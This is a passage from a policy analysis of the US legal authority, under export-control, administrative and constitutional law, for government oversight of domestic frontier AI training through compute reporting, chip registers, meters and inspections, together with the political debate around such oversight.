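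Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so this rule could reach well inside their laboratories. The EAR covers a developer's secret training methods, but not published research or basic research that scientists intend to publish. Whether the developer needs a licence to share those methods depends on the control list. In November 2026 BIS deleted the list's entry for model weights. Most training code is presumably in EAR99, the category for items not on the list, which seldom need a licence.

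BIS could change that by adding an entry for, say, the unpublished code used to train models above 10^26 operations. A developer would then need a licence before it showed the code to staff from the countries BIS chose. ECRA allows BIS to attach conditions to licences, and one condition might be a quarterly list of training runs. BIS would have to explain how the list helped to control exports, perhaps by arguing that it would identify the projects foreign staff could learn about.

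This would be a poor basis for overseeing AI. A developer could limit access to its code to citizens and green-card holders and have nothing to report. The rule would not cover the chips either, because a foreign engineer who runs a job on a cluster does not receive the chips' design. BIS's oversight of developers would depend on whom they hired, and some would respond by hiring fewer foreigners, which would not make training runs safer.

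### Controls on what Americans do

ECRA also lets the president control some activities of "US persons" even when nobody exports anything. As in the cloud proposal, the term includes American companies, so every American frontier developer is covered. But the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section limits this power to activities relating to "specific" items on a closed list:

- nuclear explosive devices
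- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services.

The Export Control Reform Act lists the activities that the government can bar Americans from supporting, and training an AI model is not on the list. Congress added the work of foreign security services in December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed restricting American support for foreign armed forces and intelligence services. As of August 2026, the only foreign services the regulations covered were still military intelligence services, in countries such as China and Russia. Even the proposed rule would not apply to a developer with no foreign military customers.

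The item on biological weapons could reach activity inside the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids Americans to support the development of chemical or biological weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide" without a licence, which presumably includes the United States. Support can be any service that the provider knows may assist such work, and BIS can tell an individual company that it needs a licence because its activity "could involve" support.

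BIS might therefore write to a developer whose model had scored alarmingly well on tests of biological-weapons knowledge, and require it to get a licence before offering the model to the public. BIS has read the power broadly before. Since 2022 it has required licences from Americans who help supply or service advanced chip factories in China, reasoning that this could support weapons of mass destruction.

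But the factories are in China and BIS knows which ones they are, whereas a general-purpose model that might someday help an unknown terrorist has a much weaker connection to a "specific" weapon. A licence requirement on these grounds would also come late, since nobody can test a model's knowledge before training it. The requirement would not cover cyber attacks or loss of control either. BIS might use the power in an emergency involving one model, but it could not base oversight of the whole industry on it.

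### IEEPA and the foreign interest

To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section then gives the president power over transactions in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

If a Singaporean company rents chips in Virginia, its contract gives it an interest in them, so the president can regulate the deal. That power does not cover OpenAI renting the same chips from Oracle, because neither party is foreign. BIS therefore had to limit the cloud proposal to foreign customers.

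The Act also lets the president require reports from "any person" before, during or after a transaction. But this power, too, applies only where there is a foreign interest or where officials need the reports to enforce the rest of the Act.

A president who wanted to stretch IEEPA might argue that foreigners have "any interest" in the chips of several American AI companies because foreign funds own shares in those companies. Courts have sometimes read the phrase broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury keep an Illinois charity's assets frozen because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in them, even though the charity legally owned them. But shareholders do not normally have a claim to a company's equipment, and if they did, IEEPA would apply to almost every large company on the American stock market.

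The argument is stronger for imports, because most AI chips come from Taiwan and the Act explicitly mentions importation. A president could try to allow chips in only if the buyer agreed to report how it used them. However, the president would have to show that the reports helped to deal with the foreign threat behind the emergency, which would be difficult. The condition also would not cover chips already in the country.

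### The tariff decision

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to put tariffs on imports from all trading partners. The government argued that the Act's power to "regulate" importation allowed this. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that Congress does not delegate its power to tax by using the word "regulate".

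The decision does not directly forbid a reporting or licensing rule for AI chips, because such a rule is not a tax. It probably does not threaten the cloud proposal either, because identity checks on foreign customers are close to what presidents have always done under the Act. The six justices also declined to define the limits of the power over imports, so the argument about conditions on chip imports remains open.

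Part of the majority's reasoning is less helpful to a domestic overseer. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, such as investigate, block or prohibit, and the majority described each as a way of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A company that trains a model in Texas on chips it already owns is not a foreign actor or engaged in foreign commerce. The Court did not have to decide this point, but lower courts would take its description seriously.

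### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

Two other lines of Supreme Court cases would matter if BIS tried to license domestic computing without a new law.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a very large new power must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine-or-testing rule for 84 million workers. The justices consider how much is at stake and whether any agency has used the statute that way before.

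A domestic licence for large AI clusters would do badly under the major questions doctrine because of its economic stakes and its novelty. Chief Justice Roberts's list of major questions in the tariff case includes an eviction ban with an economic impact of nearly $50 billion, while OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft alone was worth $250 billion. BIS has never used ECRA to require a licence for the domestic use of a commercial product, and from 2009 it maintained that even renting computing power to foreigners was outside the EAR.

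Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the Chief Justice's opinion that relied on the doctrine. Justice Kagan and two other justices reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. According to Venable (2026), it is still unsettled how large a question has to be for the doctrine to apply, and whether it is a strict requirement of clear wording or one aid to interpretation among several.

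A domestic AI rule could attract more votes for the major-questions doctrine than the tariffs did. The three dissenters in the tariff case had joined earlier major-questions rulings but favoured an exception for foreign affairs, which would not cover a rule about data centres in Texas. Justice Kagan's group has often read regulatory statutes generously, but it would need broader language than "within the same foreign country".

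The other case is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive. BIS therefore could not win merely by showing that "export" has more than one possible meaning. Its own earlier position on cloud computing would make a new reading less persuasive.

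BIS would face less legal risk if it only asked chip sellers for the names of their domestic buyers, because the cost would be small and the agency could point to an explicit power to collect information. The risk would rise sharply if BIS claimed the power to refuse permission for a training run.

### Rules without public comment

Export rules are also unusually quick to make. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the important ones and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. A company can ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts most ECRA functions from these requirements and from ordinary court review. Before changing the EAR, the president only has to notify one committee in each house of Congress and explain the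 reasons for the change.

The older export law's section on *Administrative procedure and judicial review* in the U.S. Code included a sentence that the public should be able to comment on new controls before they took effect, where practicable. Congress left that sentence out of ECRA's version.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this freedom. Its 2023 chip rule took effect on 17 November, a month before BIS stopped taking comments. It issued the Diffusion Rule as an "interim final rule", meaning it adopted the rule first and asked for comments afterwards. According to Morrison Foerster, the comment period for the remote-access rule of November 2026 runs until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

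A domestic rule under another statute would normally have to go through the full notice-and-comment process, which often takes a year or more. The Administrative Procedure Act has an exception for foreign affairs, but a rule for American companies operating in the United States would not qualify. The Act also has an exception for emergencies, which courts read narrowly. BIS put its 2024 reporting rule for developers out for comment first, and the rule was still only a proposal four months later.

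BIS might try to avoid the delay by issuing a domestic rule under ECRA. It could then argue that companies had no right to ordinary court review, and that *Loper Bright*, which rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, did not apply. But ECRA exempts only the functions that officials exercise under it. A company would reply that licensing a data centre in Texas is not such a function, so a judge would still have to decide whether the statute reaches domestic computing. The company could also claim that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers. Courts rarely accept that claim, but the missing word "domestic" would give it a better chance than usual.

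Even under ECRA, a new reporting form would also be subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act. That act normally requires an agency to invite comments and get approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more people or companies.

### What Congress would have to enact

The table sets out the least that Congress would have to add for each tool to work on American companies at home.

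| Tool | What existing law supports | Minimum new provision |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Checks on foreign customers, under IEEPA | A duty on cloud providers to identify and report every customer above a set amount of computing power |
| Data-centre licence | Licences for chips that leave the country | A ban on operating more than a set amount of computing power without approval, with grounds for refusal and a power to suspend a run |
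| Chip register | Probably records of domestic sales, to catch smugglers | A duty on sellers and owners to report, and permission to use the data to oversee AI |
| Location checks | Perhaps some checks on domestic chips, to catch smugglers | A duty on owners to answer location checks or admit inspectors |
| Checks on use | Almost nothing | A duty to keep logs and samples of work, and a right for inspectors to see them and install meters |
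| Developers' reports | Surveys under the Defense Production Act, if its survey power is still in force | A permanent duty to report training runs, clusters and incidents |

The *Data collection authority of President* section of the U.S. Code, in the law on military procurement, also lets the president require reports and inspect records. This authority probably covers only the information officials need to run defence-industry programmes, so it is not a safe substitute for a new reporting duty.

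The shortest amendment would delete the word "foreign" from ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer. BIS could then treat a chip sale in Texas like one in Malaysia. But the definition applies to every item BIS controls, so the agency would also gain power over domestic sales of machine tools, laboratory equipment and much else. Congress would do better to write a separate section that covers only AI chips above a set total of TPP. That section should also state whether ECRA's exemption from public comment and court review applies, because otherwise the first company to receive an order would probably ask a court to decide.

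## Constitutional and privacy limits on collecting the data

Even if Congress passed such a law, companies could argue that the Constitution forbids parts of it. The Fourth Amendment protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, the First protects speech, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits what cloud providers may tell the government, but Congress can amend it.

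### Records held by someone else

Police generally need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence of a crime. Since the 1970s, however, courts have given little protection to records that a person has handed to somebody else, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank. It applied the same reasoning to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

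The best precedent for a cloud reporting duty is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged banks' duties under the Bank Secrecy Act to keep customer records and report large cash transactions. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld both duties. The Court held that keeping the records did not amount to seizing customers' papers, because the bank had been a party to every transaction. It found the reports reasonable because they covered a limited class of unusually large transactions and the banks already had much of the information. It also held that banks could not refuse to report by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because companies do not have that right.

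The Court did not decide whether customers could object to the reports, because no depositor had claimed to make cash transactions above $10,000 and so none had a personal stake in them. A frontier developer would have that stake, because it would know that its provider had to report it. Two justices in the *Shultz* majority also wrote separately that significantly extending the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions.

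### Location data after *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court began to limit the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that obtaining a week of a person's phone-location records from a wireless carrier is a search. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a Virginia bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google's records showed each phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The Court ruled that obtaining even two hours of these records was a search, although Google held them. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

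Five justices gave three main reasons. Location records reveal intimate details of a person's life. People do not really choose to share them, because using a phone's services is part of ordinary life. Users also regard the records as their own, like the emails, documents and photographs they keep on Google's servers.

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, on his blog TeachPrivacy (2026), expects the third-party doctrine to become very narrow. Before *Chatrie*, some courts still applied it broadly. The lawyer William Fallon cites a 2025 ruling in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. The *Chatrie* majority did not overrule *Miller*. It contrasted location records with the "limited types of personal information" in bank and telephone records, so the older cases on those records still stand.

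### Inspections without warning

A regulator inspecting a business doesn't have to meet the same standard as police investigating a crime, but it can't demand records on the spot. Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests and show the records to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. The justices did not question the duty to keep the records.

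The remedy is fairly easy to write into law. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause to suspect a violation. If the company objects, an administrative judge can decide whether it has to comply. An AI overseer should also be able to order a company to preserve its logs in the meantime, since a dispute could last longer than a training run. The Court accepted a similar precaution for hotels, saying that police could guard a register until the hearing if they suspected the owner might tamper with it.

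The government could argue that it needs no such procedure because frontier AI is a "closely regulated" industry, for which courts allow inspections without a warrant. But when the U.S. Supreme Court considered hotels, it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car scrapyard. It refused to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. The government could make a stronger case that frontier AI poses such a risk, but the industry has almost no history of close regulation. Rory Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, also concluded that the hotel decision seems to narrow the exception. Congress would be safer giving companies a chance to object.

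### Customer files, chip locations and workload data

Collecting cloud customer records is the easiest for the government to defend. A report that a company rented 50,000 chips for three months is much like a bank's report of a large cash deposit. The provider was a party to the deal and needs the figures to bill the customer, and the figures reveal nothing about anyone's private life. Under *Shultz*, the government can probably require such reports if they cover only large customers.

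The logs of internet addresses in the 2024 cloud proposal would be harder to defend. Google's Location History also drew on internet addresses, and a year of logs could show when an engineer was at home, in the office or abroad. An engineer could cite *Chatrie* if officials collected these records without a warrant. An overseer of frontier developers can avoid this argument by not collecting the logs, since it needs to know which company is using the chips but doesn't need to know where the company's staff are.

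*Chatrie* has little bearing on chip locations. The Court protected phone location records because a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, whereas the location of a chip in a server rack doesn't reveal anyone's movements. A company might still object that software on its own machines is reporting to the government. The government could reply that it is only asking where industrial equipment is, much as it asks for the address of a chemical plant. No court seems to have ruled on such a scheme, but the government would probably win. A chip in a private house would be a harder case, because the Court has held that monitoring even a simple radio beeper is a search if it shows what is inside a home. The 1,000-H100 minimum suggested earlier for a chip register would exclude nearly all chips in private houses.

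The law on live workload data, such as power readings, logs and copied network traffic, is much less settled. The nearest precedent on power readings concerns homes. Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electric utility, used meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that this was a search, because the readings could reveal what people were doing indoors, but that it was reasonable, because the city wanted the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. The court warned that the result might change if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues tested for detecting AI training takes two readings a second, far more than Naperville's meters did.

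A company has a weaker claim to privacy in a data centre than a person has at home, and a regulator could rely on the rules for workplace inspections. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a safety inspector whom the owner turns away needs a warrant, but can get one by showing that the agency chose the site under a neutral plan. Random checks of chips or segments of a training run would fit that rule well. Continuous monitoring fits less well because it never ends, so Congress should let a company challenge the order before anyone installs a meter. Congress should also restrict the use of the data in criminal cases, since courts more readily accept searches whose main purpose is not catching criminals.

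Network taps carry the most legal risk. A tap on a cluster that serves customers could copy millions of people's conversations with a chatbot. Those people would have a much stronger privacy claim than the developer, and the tap could also violate the federal wiretapping law. An overseer could reduce the risk by tapping only clusters used solely for training, or by recording how much data passes between chips but not what it contains. Officials could still act without a warrant in an emergency, an exception that the majority in *Chatrie* left in place.

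### What a cloud provider may volunteer

Without a new law, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids cloud providers from voluntarily telling a government overseer about their large customers. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* covers providers that offer electronic communications or "remote computing" to the public, and bars them from giving customer records to a government agency except in listed situations. Remote computing includes storage and processing, so it should cover an ordinary cloud service. A provider might argue that a specially negotiated contract for a whole data centre is not an offer to the public, but relying on that argument would be risky.

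The exceptions let a provider hand over a customer's records without any legal process if:

- the customer consents
- the disclosure is necessary to provide the service or protect the provider's own rights or property
- the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

The emergency exception also covers the contents of communications, according to the U.S. Code (2010). It might apply if a provider found a customer using a model to design a pathogen, but an unusually large training run is hardly an emergency by itself.

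Usage totals that name the customer almost certainly fall under the Act, because the U.S. Code protects any "record or other information pertaining to" a customer. A combined total for all customers probably doesn't. The table shows what the government needs to compel disclosure under the U.S. Code section *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*.

| Information | What officials need |
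|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, session times, length and type of service | A subpoena |
| More detailed usage logs | A court order, based on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Stored files, such as training data and weights | Usually a warrant |
| Total chip-hours of all customers, without names | The Act probably does not apply |

It is unclear whether the number of chips a customer rents belongs in the first row. If it belongs in the second, a regulator could not get it through routine checks, because those are not criminal investigations. A new reporting law should therefore say explicitly that it overrides the Stored Communications Act. Alternatively, Congress could require customers above a certain size to consent in their contracts to the reports.

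The Act also lets a provider give customer records, though not contents, to anyone outside government, so a provider could in principle send usage totals to a private verification body. If that body were collecting them for the government, a court might treat it as part of the government. The Act does not cover chip sellers, so Nvidia could report its buyers. A developer is also free to report its own computing.

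### Is training a model speech?

The First Amendment argument began with export controls. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the rules treated posting its source code online as an export that needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of a federal appeals court held that source code can be protected speech because scientists use it to express ideas. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline or court review. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened the rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the point.

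Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Another federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may have good reason to regulate what code does. The decision binds federal courts in only four states.

A developer could extend these cases to training by arguing that its training code is speech, as Bernstein's program was, and that training turns this code and a large body of text into a model that produces more speech. It could then compare a limit on computing power to a limit on printing presses, and cite the 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

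The first step is well supported, but the other two are doubtful. Bernstein wrote his program for other people to read, but people don't read a model's weights to learn what its developer thinks. The government would argue that training is an industrial process and that a safety rule concerns what the resulting system can do. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing code that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the code did. Courts usually allow a rule aimed at function if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. No appeals court appears to have decided whether training a model is protected expression. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat even a chatbot's answers as speech.

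A rule triggered by training compute would be easier to defend in court than one triggered by a model's capabilities, even though compute is a poorer measure of danger. A threshold of 10^27 training operations does not depend on what a model says, whereas a rule for models that can explain how to make a virus more infectious looks more like a rule about content, which courts examine far more strictly. The government could reply that it is regulating a dangerous capability and not an opinion.

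### Forbidding and reporting

A power to forbid training would face the hardest First Amendment test if training counted as speech, because courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, such a law needs a short deadline for the decision and prompt court review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come reasonably close to meeting these requirements, with time limits, a quick hearing and access to the courts. A data-centre licence under ECRA would be further from meeting them, because ECRA exempts most decisions from ordinary court review, and the judges in *Bernstein* objected to the lack of such review. If training were not speech, the developer would have no First Amendment claim against the ban itself.

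A duty to report compels a company to speak, although it does not stop anyone from training or publishing. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. That decision concerned advertising, and courts disagree about how far it extends. Still, companies routinely file confidential figures with tax, drug and aviation regulators, and courts would be reluctant to endanger those filings. A duty to report chips, chip-hours and training dates would therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

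Requiring companies to report judgements carries more legal risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against two state laws that required this kind of report. One made social media companies explain how they defined categories such as hate speech, and the other made online businesses assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. The reports under the second law went to the state in confidence, but the court ruled against it anyway. An AI company could challenge a duty to assess catastrophic risks on the same grounds. The government's best answer is that those laws required opinions about lawful speech, while a safety report describes physical dangers from the company's own product.

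The main current test is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish "high-level" summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* gives the course of the case). A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The company has appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in support of the law, which argues that a few large companies control information the public needs. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

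Even if xAI wins its challenge to AB 2013, rules requiring confidential reports of computing power might survive. AB 2013 requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, which reveals more about how they build their models than a count of chips does.

### Trade secrets

Frontier developers treat their training methods, and often the size of their runs, as trade secrets. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To get its pesticides approved, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data, which the agency could publish or use to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property, and that whether the government had taken that property depended on what it had promised. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as secret,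 so using or publishing those data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the law expressly allowed some disclosure, and a company that still applied had accepted those terms.

Confidential filing answers most of this claim. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, and it keeps that value if only a few officials see the report. Federal employees already commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without authority. Congress could add an exemption from freedom-of-information requests and a ban on using one developer's data to help another. These promises would bind the government in practice, because under *Monsanto* a company could demand compensation if officials later published what it had filed in confidence. But the promises would not protect companies from spies, and a company whose secrets leaked might struggle to recover its losses.

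Public disclosure is riskier for the government. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge in xAI's case found the company's trade-secret claim unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", which leaves room for a better-supported claim. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. That makes it harder for xAI to show that complying would expose trade secrets.

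The government could also argue, as in *Monsanto*, that a developer accepts disclosure in return for permission to train or sell a model. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) weakened that argument. The Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. Whether a court would treat a frontier model like a dangerous pesticide might depend on how much evidence of danger Congress had collected.

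### Meters and inspectors on private property

Installing equipment raises a separate property claim. The Supreme Court held in *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) that a law forcing a landlord to accept a cable company's small box on her roof took her property, however little space it used. An overseer's meter kept in a data centre might count as a taking for the same reason. The compensation would probably be small, and Congress could avoid the issue by making the operator buy and own an approved meter, as building codes do with smoke detectors. The overseer could still seal the meter against tampering.

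Evaluators who work inside a company would also need a right to enter. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said the government can generally make access for health and safety inspections a condition of a permit. An evaluator's access would be easier to defend if it were tied to a licence for a risky activity and limited to what the evaluator needed to check. It is less certain that the government could require a company to host an evaluator all year, with roughly the same access as an employee.

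## Political support, agency capacity and the risk of misuse

Congress could write a law that avoids most of these constitutional objections if enough members wanted to. Chip controls have strong support in both parties, but many supporters want American companies to have more computing power than Chinese ones, and don't want to inspect the American companies or slow them down. Domestic oversight would also need an agency with enough staff to run it and safeguards against officials who might use it to punish a company.

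### Support that stops at the border

A White House spokesman, asked about the Senate's 3 December hearing on Nvidia, said the most advanced chips "must go to U.S. SI [Super Intelligence] innovators, not Chinese shell companies" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). On this view, strict controls abroad and light rules at home serve the same goal. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House told agencies to explore location verification for exported chips and to remove regulations that held American developers back. It wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models, but only in partnership with the developers.

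Some China hawks want both export controls and domestic oversight of AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut off AI trade with China. Later that year he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before release. Senator Mark Warner, the Democrat behind the 2026 bill on testing models before release, also signed a letter protesting against a cut in BIS's funds, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, by contrast objected to the Diffusion Rule and wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected that idea by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

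The hawks have one reason of their own to collect data inside the United States. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes a letter of 12 November in which senators urged the Commerce Department to address the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as well as smuggling and remote access. To find those subsidiaries, BIS would have to know who buys and rents AI chips in the United States and who owns those companies. A hawk could therefore support a register of domestic buyers, and perhaps identity checks. But the hawk has no further use for the register once it shows that a buyer is American, and does not need to know what the buyer is training.

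### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. House Democrats have since asked whether anyone halted the inquiry.

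The case became a scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to their Chinese counterparts. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Senators in Televised Hearing* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that he was back in the job by the time of the Senate hearing, and conceded that he had not seen "Nvidia's place in geopolitics" clearly enough. He told the senators he did not believe the former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese agent. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

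Huang now accepts that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said this happens after Nvidia has sold the chips to computer makers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang answered that their customers were "not my customers" and that identifying the end users was a real problem. A domestic register that relied only on Nvidia's sales records would have the same problem.

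Republicans were as hard on Huang as Democrats were. Katie Britt accused him of arrogance, and Pete Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said national security was still in jeopardy, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). President Trump was milder, writing that the federal investigation should be tough and concise, and that Huang should be allowed to carry on if it found nothing important.

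The affair has made it easier to pass laws on where chips go, as Scott's support for the Chip Security Act that same day suggests, but it has done little to advance oversight of American developers. The reported questions were about China, smuggling and Huang's own conduct, and a senator who is furious with Nvidia over Megaspeed could still oppose limits on what OpenAI trains.

### Chip makers and cloud companies

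Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule misguided when it came out in January 2025, and complained that it would put officials in control of how American companies designed and sold their products. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip makers' trade group that shares Nvidia's obvious interest in foreign sales, said the government had rushed the rule out without proper consultation and that the rule would hand markets to foreign competitors.

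In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use its own tracking software, and on 30 November it promised tighter export safeguards, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026). The company evidently prefers a tool that it runs and can change to one that the government orders it to build. A register of domestic sales would cost Nvidia little, but a limit on training might cost it a great deal because the frontier developers and their cloud providers are among its largest customers.

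Cloud companies disagree with one another. An Oracle executive wrote that the Diffusion Rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Microsoft also wanted the limits on countries such as Poland removed. Yet in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), Microsoft had proposed that the government license highly capable models and the data centres that run them, and that data-centre operators be required to know their customers. Microsoft is the clearest example of a company readier to accept a tool at home than abroad. However, a licence for large data centres would burden Microsoft less than it would a new competitor, and Microsoft made the proposal when its partner OpenAI was well ahead.

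### The call to pace development

Frontier developers have been more willing than chip makers to support export rules. In April 2025 Anthropic asked BIS to keep the Diffusion Rule and tighten it by lowering the number of chips that buyers in the middle group of countries could get without a licence. OpenAI wanted to keep the division of countries into groups but change its terms.

In the United States, OpenAI's position has shifted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency for powerful models in 2023, but told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development.

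Employees had acted first, on 28 July, when more than 1,100 people at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 had signed by the time of the Institute for Progress's August report. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown, and they would need tools like the verification methods described earlier. But they signed as individuals, and most of their employers have not committed to any particular law.

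David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", has been the most prominent opponent. In September he argued that the companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to be disciplined through product liability, not a system of approvals (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also thought that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). When Amodei published his outline for legislation on 30 November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it against competitors.

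A company can slow down by itself, as Sacks says, and Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's competitors are carrying on. Liability takes effect after the harm, and victims would need evidence of what the developer knew, which is the sort of evidence that reporting duties create.

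Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to requiring a licence to train, which incumbents can get more easily than small competitors can, than to requiring companies to report. The FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest duties only on the largest companies, and a small competitor would have to do little to comply until it trained a very large model.

Some of Amodei's critics support regulation. Karpf wants rules for AI companies but doesn't want Amodei to write them, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that his proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. Domestic oversight would probably have a better chance in Congress if its main advocate were not one of the companies it would cover.

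### Civil-liberties and safety groups

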